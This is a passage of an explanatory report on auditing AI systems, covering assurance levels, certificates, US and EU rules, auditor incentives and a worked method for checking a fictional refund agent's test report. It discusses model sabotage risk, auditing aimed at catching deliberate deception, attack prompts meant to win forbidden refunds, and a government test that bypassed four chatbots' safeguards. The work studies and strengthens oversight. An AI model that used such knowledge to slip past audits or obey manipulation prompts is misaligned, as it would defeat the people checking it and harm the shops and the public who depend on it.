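| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months with partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, records of computing use and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
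| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Perhaps late 2027, with large investments |

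AAL-1 auditors can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they can't tell whether staff follow the company's written procedures. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, so they can catch a company that reports only its best results. They would probably miss a secret training run. Only the two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception.

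Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that it is technically hard for auditors to account for the developer's use of computing power in enough detail to rule out large hidden projects. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the levels above.

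It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The classification of this review as an audit is not fully independent, because three of the paper's co-authors work at METR. Others work at Apollo Research, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which certifies products. All of these organisations could gain work if audits became common.

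A high assurance level doesn't mean a company's safeguards are good, since auditors could conclude with high assurance that they are poor. It also doesn't replace statistics, because 100 trials without an error give the same upper bound on the error rate at AAL-4 as at AAL-1.

### Certificates of good management

A vendor may answer a question about accuracy or security with a certificate. Buyers are likely to see two kinds, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, and both concern how a company runs its business.

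*ISO/IEC 42001* is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn a certificate, a company must show an outside auditor that it has a working management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a procedure for correcting problems.

A *SOC 2* report contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls that a service company uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. A control might revoke employees' access on the day they leave, or require a second person to approve every software change. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often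 six months to a year.

Neither document establishes an error rate. Suppose two vendors of invoice screeners both measure accuracy every month, report it to management and record what management decides. One screener is 97% accurate and the other is 80% accurate, which its vendor's managers have accepted for now. Both vendors could hold the same certificate. Even in a SOC 2 report that covers processing integrity, the auditor gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, not on the share of frauds that the model catches.

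In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish audits of a company's processes from audits of the technology, and regard each as an incomplete signal of quality. Their method combines the two. They assume that good design and management lead to better systems. They call this premise widely accepted but acknowledge that proving it would take long-term studies in several fields.

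Evidence about a vendor's processes makes a test report more believable. If a SOC 2 auditor has confirmed that nobody can change the live software without a record, the buyer has more reason to think the version in use is the one in the test report. Good records also make it harder for a vendor to hide bad benchmark runs.

Some firms now sell management checks and tests together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and repeats them every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain if this market grows. Adding tests fills part of the gap left by management checks, but a buyer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

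### What the rules require

By December 2026, governments in Europe and the United States had adopted several sets of rules on testing or auditing AI. Most cover who does the testing or auditing and what the developer must document, but not how strong the evidence must be.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating test results directly. Article 15 requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to decide who gets a loan, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Its technical documentation must describe the test procedures, data and metrics and include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider checks its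 own compliance. (An invoice screener for companies would probably not count as high-risk.)

The EU AI Act requires providers to document their tests and declare their results, but it does not set a minimum accuracy, a number of trials or a method for measuring robustness. The European standards bodies have not finished the technical standards that are supposed to supply these details. An amending law also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported.

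The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Its signatories agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers have signed, but at the start of 2026 Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, was signed on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Starting a year later, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

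According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and it sets audit rules on access, reporting, record-keeping and publication. These rules govern how an audit is conducted, and the summary doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Because each developer writes its own framework, an auditor might find that a developer fully complies with a framework that calls for weak tests.

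California has chosen to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, which the state will judge without prescribing its own. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards will be relevant but not conclusive.

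The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. It also bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both bills. These standards cover the auditor's conduct, so an honest, independent auditor can still rely on a test that is too small.

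Newsom also appointed a group of experts who were due to report in November. He asked them to recommend whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Such audit standards could fill the gap that SB 813 and AB 1405 leave.

The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Accredited firms like hers would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the missing definitions do make it harder to compare two such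 assessments.

Stricter law might not produce better evidence. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests done for show. Both could be right, depending on the minimum the law sets. The cheapest audit would satisfy a law that requires only that an audit take place, but if auditors had to state how likely their tests were to find a serious fault, readers could at least see how weak a very cheap audit was.

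### Who should pay the auditor?

The organisations that assess frontier AI get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI companies. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares auditors who depend on AI companies with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to grade each bundle. If an employee at one agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this. A strict agency would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for lenient grading came about a decade later and were too small to threaten any agency's survival.

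Scholl criticises a proposal for licensed private verifiers. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom supports one version, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have described a similar one. As Scholl summarises it, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers who chose to take part would receive some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the standards were met could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" about AI systems from political decisions about what to do with them. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, although the final law gives developers much less legal protection than the proposal would.

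The case for private auditors is also practical. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that private auditors would stop one institution from controlling all oversight of AI. Under the proposal, competition should also encourage verifiers to invent better tests. Scholl replies that verifiers will instead compete on speed and price, and meet only the government's minimum standards.

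How well Scholl's comparison fits depends on who is harmed when the audit is wrong. A company that buys an invoice screener loses its own money to undetected fraud, so it has a reason to prefer a vendor with a strict auditor. If the harm falls mainly on strangers, as with a model that helps someone attack a hospital, neither the developer nor the customer has the same incentive. The comparison is also stronger for rare disasters than for everyday errors, because a lenient auditor could keep a good reputation for years before the first disaster.

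One remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that developers can't shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. But a regulator could still have auditors compete on skill, without letting developers choose among them, by planting known faults in test systems and assigning more work to the auditors who find the most.

Brundage and colleagues accept that private auditors should do most of the work but take the conflict of interest seriously. Their proposed safeguards include the following:

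- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and payment doesn't depend on the result.
- No single client provides a large part of an audit firm's income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients.
- Auditors disclose their financial ties, and people wait for a period before they move between an auditor and a developer.
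- Contracts follow standard terms on access, independence and reporting.
- An oversight body inspects the audits themselves and can withdraw an auditor's credentials.

Under SB 813, verification organisations may accept market rates from the company they assess, but not payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues don't consider this enough, since auditors may still believe that their next contract depends on a favourable report. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from a source other than the audited company. Insurers might pay, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could pay from a common fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. There is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work,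 and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular one.

### What developers do with outside findings

Even a well-paid, fully independent auditor can't make a developer act on a report. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The study classifies 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

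For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action in only one case.

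The 86% isn't the share of findings that companies ignored, because a developer may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found it. Problems that AISI and its American counterpart find before release may never appear in a public report. But an unannounced fix is of little use to a customer, who can't tell whether the fault was fixed. If outside researchers report that the invoice screener approves forged invoices from a certain template, and the vendor's next report doesn't mention the problem, the customer should assume that the forgery still works until somebody tests the new version.

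## What an auditor should require before accepting a report

In this section, "auditor" means the person who decides whether to rely on a vendor's test report, who may work for an audit firm or for the buyer. Most vendors use one report to support several claims, and the auditor can accept one, accept another in a narrower form and reject a third.

### What existing guidance covers

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of the circumstances of a test. An *audit card* has six parts:

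- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated and why, and what would make the result obsolete;
- how they did it, and how the scores bear on the purpose;
- what access, time, money and computing power they had;
- how the evaluators were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get a mistake corrected.

Throughout the card, the evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 to 2 points for each part. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators had tested (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15), but much worse on access (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen reports contained nothing about access, and 17 contained nothing about choice or payment.

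These scores measure how much a report discloses, not the quality of the test. A report gets full marks for review even if nobody reviewed the work, as long as it discloses this and explains why. A complete audit card can therefore describe a poor test. The card also sets no minimum number of trials.

Kaur's 22-field template for red-team tests that found no harmful answers covers the numbers that audit cards lack. Testers report the exact number of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, the upper bound on the failure rate, and how often the test detects a known fault. They also report how the model handled reworded prompts and unfamiliar types of attack, and the smallest difference they had planned to detect. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful answers and an exact total.

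The template has no field for who ran the test, who paid for it, whether the safeguards were on or when the result expires. It also defines a variable incorrectly. In Kaur's text, the correction for similar prompts uses the number of prompts per template, but the form defines the same letter as the number of responses per prompt. Anyone who follows the form literally, with one response per prompt, will make no correction.

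The main American guidance for accuracy tests is AI 800-2, which NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to that draft. An auditor who cites AI 800-2 should therefore check whether NIST has since issued a final version, and shouldn't present its voluntary practices as binding.

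The draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), evaluators should record settings such as the model's reasoning effort and the randomness of its wording, and set a token limit so that one system can't beat another by using more computing power. To help detect contamination, benchmark makers can add a unique string of characters to their questions and later check whether it was in a model's training data.

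AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. NIST planned guidance on other types of test, and in November 2026 it released a draft on measuring *uplift*, the extra help that people get from an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February. The International Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, builds on AI 800-2 but leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results, although buyers need help with both.

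Staufer and colleagues, Kaur and NIST agree on the essentials. Evaluators should define what they are measuring, describe how they measured it and explain why the result should hold in real use. An auditor can combine their advice into a procedure of eight steps:

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false.
2. Match the version, settings and safeguards in the test to those in use.
3. Obtain the result and log for every case.
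4. Recompute the figures.
5. Rerun a sample.
6. Check the judge against people.
7. Examine the linking assumption.
8. Set the events that end the report's validity.

The early steps take little work, and an auditor who finds a serious fault in one of them can send the report back without doing the rest.

### Restating the claim and matching the system

In a fictional case, an online shop wants an AI agent to decide on refund requests and pay the money without a person's approval. The agent will handle 2 million conversations a year. Its vendor describes it as "97% accurate and secure against manipulation". The vendor reports that the agent correctly decided 582 of 600 test tickets, which the shop had drawn at random from last year's refund requests. It also reports that the agent resisted all 520 attack prompts, which the vendor's staff had built from 52 templates.

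"97% accurate" could refer to those 600 tickets, to all of last year's requests or to next year's. The auditor and the vendor agree on a version that next year's records could prove false: "In at least 95% of the shop's refund conversations next year, the agent will make the decision that the shop's written policy prescribes." The shop chose 95% because its own clerks get about one decision in twenty wrong.

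The auditor restates "secure against manipulation" as "An outsider who uses only the chat window has less than a 1% chance per try of obtaining a refund that the policy forbids." This claim is much weaker than the vendor's, but a test can check it. The auditor should set both limits, chat-only access and the 1% chance, before looking at the results again.

Next, the vendor lists each part of the system it tested: the model, prompt, tools, settings and safeguards. The shop's technicians compare the list with the system that customers will use. They notice that the vendor ran the attack prompts with a message filter on but sells the filter as an optional extra, so the shop has to buy the filter or ask for another test without it.

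The vendor's agent also runs on a model from another company. If that company can update the model without notice, the version in use may stop matching the version in the report even if the vendor changes nothing. The shop should therefore require a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

### Individual results and recomputed figures

An auditor needs more than a summary table to check a score. The vendor should supply one row per ticket, with the customer's request, the agent's decision, the correct decision and the amount paid, along with logs that the agent could not alter. The rows should include runs that crashed or that the vendor left out. If the vendor reported on 600 tickets but the log listed 640, because the vendor had dropped 40 for technical errors, counting those 40 as failures would reduce the score to 91%.

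The individual results also show what kinds of errors the agent makes. In 12 of the 18 wrong decisions, it refused a valid refund, and in the other six it paid too much. Refused customers usually complain, but customers who receive too much may not, so the shop is less likely to notice overpayments.

The auditor can now recompute the score and its uncertainty. A *Wilson interval*, which is more reliable than the usual approximation for a score this close to 100%, runs from about 95.3% to 98.1%. Across 2 million conversations a year, that means about 38,000 to 94,000 wrong decisions, including about 9,000 to 43,000 overpayments. The vendor could truthfully have reported 97% without mentioning any of these numbers.

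The 97% needs an interval if it is used to describe more than the agent's performance on these 600 tickets in this run, for which it is exact. The shop wants to know about other tickets, so it needs the interval. NIST discusses this distinction in AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on benchmark statistics. As ExecutiveGov explains, accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions can differ and require different calculations.

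The attack test is the same size as AdvBench, so if its prompts were independent, a clean result would give the same upper bound of 0.57%, below the agreed limit of 1%. But each template produced ten prompts, and correcting for a modest correlation of 0.1 within templates leaves the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. This raises the bound to roughly 1.1%, so the auditor can no longer conclude that the system meets the limit.

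The vendor can't estimate the correlation from this test, because every prompt had the same result. If all ten prompts from a template always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 52 trials and the bound would be 5.6%. The auditor could estimate the correlation by running the same prompts on an older version of the agent that some of them defeat, or on the current agent with its filter off. Until then, the 1.1% bound depends on an assumed correlation, which the report should state.

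Even a low success rate per try may not protect the shop. A true rate of 0.5% is below both 0.57% and 1.1%, so the clean result doesn't rule it out. At that rate, a fraudster who makes 200 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The shop also needs to know how many tries a fraudster would get before someone closed the account, and how easily the fraudster could open another.

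### Rerunning a sample and checking the judge

Recomputation can't show whether the vendor reported the best of several runs or used results from another version. To check for this, the auditor draws 60 of the 600 tickets at random and runs them on the system the shop will use. If the 97% is right, about two should fail. Six or more would fail only about 1% of the time, so that would be a good reason to stop and ask the vendor to explain. A sample of 60 is too small to distinguish 97% from 95%, but it can expose a large discrepancy in an hour or two.

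The auditor should run each of these tickets several times, because a single run can't show whether the agent is consistent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to NIST's benchmark guidance.

For the attack test, fresh prompts are more useful than repeats. If the correlation is the same as before, another 520 prompts from the old templates would add only as much evidence as about 85 independent prompts, while 520 prompts from 52 new templates would add as much evidence as 274.

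All these figures also depend on the judge, here a program that compares the agent's decision with an answer key. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The people who mark the sample shouldn't know the judge's verdicts, or they may simply agree with them.

Suppose the shop's staff check 100 of the 582 tickets that the judge passed and find four wrong decisions. Applied to all 582, that error rate would add about 23 errors and reduce the accuracy from 97% to 93%. Because the estimate comes from only four mistakes, the accuracy on these tickets could be from about 87% to 96%. The judge's errors would create more uncertainty than the choice of tickets.

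Even if staff found no mistakes among the 100, the judge could still have wrongly passed 3% of the tickets it marked as correct, which would put the agent's accuracy at about 94%, below the agreed limit. When a result is this close to the limit, the shop should have people check every ticket. At five minutes each, 600 tickets take one person 50 hours. A second person can mark 100 of them in about eight hours to see whether the two agree. In this case the staff check all 600 and confirm the judge's total of 582.

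### The linking assumption

To apply the result to next year, the auditor has to assume customers will ask for similar things in a similar way. Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to state such assumptions. An auditor can also calculate how wrong an assumption can be before the claim fails.

For example, the shop plans to start selling gift cards, and the agent has never handled a refund for one. If gift cards make up 5% of conversations and the agent gets half of them right, its overall accuracy will fall from 97% to about 94.7%. If its accuracy on the old types of request is really 95.3%, the lower end of the interval, gift cards at just 1% of conversations would bring the total below 95%. A small change in the mix of requests could therefore make the claim false, so the shop should test gift cards separately before the launch.

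Customers may also write differently to an agent than to a clerk. The test tickets are finished records, while live customers leave out order numbers, change their minds and answer the wrong question. A trial month in which a clerk approves every payment would provide evidence of how the agent handles real customers before the shop could lose money on them.

NIST's draft framework, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The shop has done something similar by choosing tickets from its own archive, but it has no comparable source for attacks. The vendor's staff wrote the 520 attack prompts, and nothing shows that they resemble what real fraudsters will send.

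### When the report expires

Audit cards include *obsolescence criteria*, which are the changes that would make a result out of date. Staufer and colleagues give substantial retraining, new components and a different use as examples. Events like these are more useful than a fixed date alone, because a system can change the day after an audit or stay the same for two years. For the refund agent, the auditor lists the following:

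- the vendor changes the model, prompt, tools or message filter;
- the shop changes its refund policy or the largest amount the agent may pay;
- a new type of request exceeds 1% of conversations;
- anyone obtains a forbidden refund by manipulating the agent;
- a monthly check of 200 random conversations finds 13 or more wrong decisions;
- twelve months pass.

The threshold of 13 is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. At an error rate of 3%, the shop expects six wrong decisions in 200, and would find 13 or more in only about one month in a hundred. If the error rate doubled to 6%, it would find that many in roughly four months out of ten, and so would have about an 80% chance of noticing the change within three months. With a larger sample, the shop would notice sooner, but the staff would have to read more conversations.

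A change to the system may void only part of a report. If the vendor replaces only the message filter, the auditor may need to repeat the attack test and run a small check on ordinary tickets, in case the new filter blocks honest customers. If the vendor replaces the model, both sets of results are no longer valid.

### Accept, narrow or reject

The auditor of the refund agent reaches a different conclusion on each claim. The auditor accepts the restated accuracy claim:

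> We accept that version 4.2, with the settings in the annex, decides at least 95% of the shop's refund conversations correctly. It decided 582 of 600 randomly chosen tickets correctly, and the shop's staff checked every one. We assume that next year's requests will resemble last year's. This conclusion does not cover gift cards, and it no longer holds if any event listed in the annex occurs.

The attack test supports something narrower than the agreed limit of 1% for all outsiders:

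> We accept that none of 520 stored prompts, built from 52 templates, led to a forbidden refund from version 4.2 with its message filter on. If results within a template are only weakly correlated, prompts of this kind probably succeed on fewer than about 1.1% of tries. We draw no conclusion about other attacks.

The vendor's original security claim fails:

> We reject the claim that the agent is secure against manipulation. Nobody who knew its defences tried to get round them, and despite the clean result, a fraudster with 200 tries could still have a 63% chance of success. We will reconsider after two experienced testers have spent ten days trying to obtain forbidden refunds from the version in use.

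A rejection means the evidence doesn't support the claim, not that the claim is false. The shop may still buy the agent and limit the damage in other ways, for example by having a clerk approve any refund above $50.

A real report can also support a narrower claim than readers might take from it. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, tested the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could be used in an attack, in less than 12 hours of testing on each.

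GAO's test results are strong evidence that people with the investigators' skills could get past the safeguards at the time. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid, so a difference between platforms might have come from the scenario. The investigators supplemented the platforms' answers with outside sources and their own experience, which makes it hard to judge how much a beginner would gain.

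### Minimum evidence for common claims

The same approach works for other claims. The evidence in this table is a minimum, and a claim about serious harm needs more.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "97% accurate" | Results for every case in a random sample of the buyer's own cases, with an interval and the types of error | The vendor chose the cases or left out failed runs |
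| "Works dependably" | Several runs of each task, with the share of tasks solved every time | The report gives one run, or the best of several |
| "Copes with unusual inputs" | Results for each type of change, with samples of the altered inputs | The changes altered the correct answer or never reached the system |
| "Resists attack" | Testers who know the defences, a stated threat model, and success rates at several numbers of tries | The vendor ran only a stored list of prompts |
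| "Severe error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases" | About 30,000 independent cases without a severe error, and a judge that reliably detects such errors | The vendor found no errors in a few hundred cases |
| "Half as many harmful answers as the last version" | Both versions tested in the same way, with about 3,700 prompts each if the old rate was 1% | The difference could easily be due to chance |
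| "Lacks a dangerous ability" | A record of serious attempts to draw the ability out, including further training | The model failed once in a poor setup |
| "Saves staff time" | Timed work on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without the system | The vendor relied on users' own estimates |

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Vendors can reasonably object that meeting all these requirements costs too much, and small vendors may not be able to afford it. The International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. But most of Kaur's template needs only numbers that a developer already has when it runs the test, and reporting the number of prompts, templates and failures costs almost nothing.

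The most expensive step in checking the refund agent is the 58 hours of marking, which costs about $1,700 at $30 an hour. If each wrong decision costs the shop just $1 to fix, the agent's errors will cost at least $38,000 a year, so the check is clearly worthwhile. A shop with 2,000 conversations a year would expect only 38 to 94 errors, and could sensibly skip the marking and have a clerk look over the agent's decisions instead.

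The second common objection is that detailed reports expose secrets, such as customers' data, security measures or prompts that attackers could copy. Staufer and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive details, as audit reports in other fields do. GAO withheld its prompts and the methods it used to bypass the safeguards, but published how long the work took. A vendor can do the same and let the auditor read the withheld details on the vendor's premises. It has much less reason to hide the number of trials, the testers' pay or the error rate of its judge, because none of these would help an attacker.

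Keeping some test data secret improves the evidence. A vendor that can see all the test tickets can tune the agent to them, even unintentionally. The shop could give the vendor 300 tickets for development and keep the other 300 for the final test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a larger scheme of this type, in which data providers and model developers submit material and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The developers get their scores but can't train on the questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI also argues for hidden data, because models become fitted to widely available tests. His company sells such evaluations, but the contamination found in public benchmarks supports his point.

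Buyers have the most power to demand access before they sign a contract. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for American federal agencies, published a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA and NIST also plan to write checklists for other agencies. A small buyer has less bargaining power than a government, but it can ask for individual results in the contract or choose a vendor that offers them.

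The objection about time is harder to answer. If an audit takes two months and the vendor releases an update every month, the report will always describe an old version. The results go out of date, but the restated claims, the tickets, the answer key and the staff's marks remain usable, so the shop can test version 4.3 overnight on the same 600 tickets.

Individual results make that second test much more informative. Suppose version 4.3 gets 12 tickets wrong that version 4.2 got right, and gets two right that 4.2 got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, 14 changed results would split at least this unevenly only about 1% of the time. The update has probably made the agent worse, even though the drop in its score from 97% to 95.3% looks like an ordinary fluctuation. The lower end of the new interval is about 93.3%, so the auditor can no longer accept the claim of at least 95%.

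If a vendor updates its agent too often for even an overnight test, it is asking its customers to rely on its process for managing changes. The auditor should then examine that process and limit what the agent may do until someone has tested the new version.

### More evidence for greater harm

Kaur gives a formula for matching the amount of evidence to the stakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. The test must then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of at least

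L × O.

Suppose the shop considers an attack success rate of 1% unsafe and 0.5% acceptable, and thinks the two equally likely, so O is 1. It estimates that releasing an unsafe agent would cost ten times as much as a needless delay, so it needs evidence that shifts the odds tenfold. The 520 clean results would shift them by a factor of nearly 14 if they were independent, but only about 4 after the correction for templates, which isn't enough.

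The shop can run more prompts, or it can reduce the possible harm. If a limit of $50 per refund brings the cost of a mistake down to three times that of a delay, a threefold shift is enough and the existing test meets the requirement. The test still has to represent the attacks that matter, which these prompts may not. Better prior evidence also reduces the required shift. If a thorough review of the agent's design convinced the auditor that the agent was three times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe, the required shift would fall from 10 to about 3.3.

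The number of prompts needed grows slowly as the stakes rise. In this comparison, each tenfold increase in L adds only about 457 clean, independent prompts, while a tenfold drop in the failure rate multiplies the number by ten.

An auditor can decide how much to check by first considering the worst plausible outcome. If mistakes are small and easy to reverse, as with an agent that sorts incoming emails, it may be enough to restate the claim, check the version and recompute the vendor's figures. A report on an agent that pays out money should go through all eight steps. When a failure could injure people, the testers should also be independent of the vendor and have the deeper access that higher assurance levels require.

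Kaur's template has a field for catastrophic failures that are too rare for any feasible test to detect. In it, the developer states that clean test results can't certify the system and lists the other evidence the developer relies on. That evidence might include physical limits on what the system can do or a separate mechanism that shuts it down. An auditor should refuse the report if the developer leaves this field empty and offers a larger benchmark instead.
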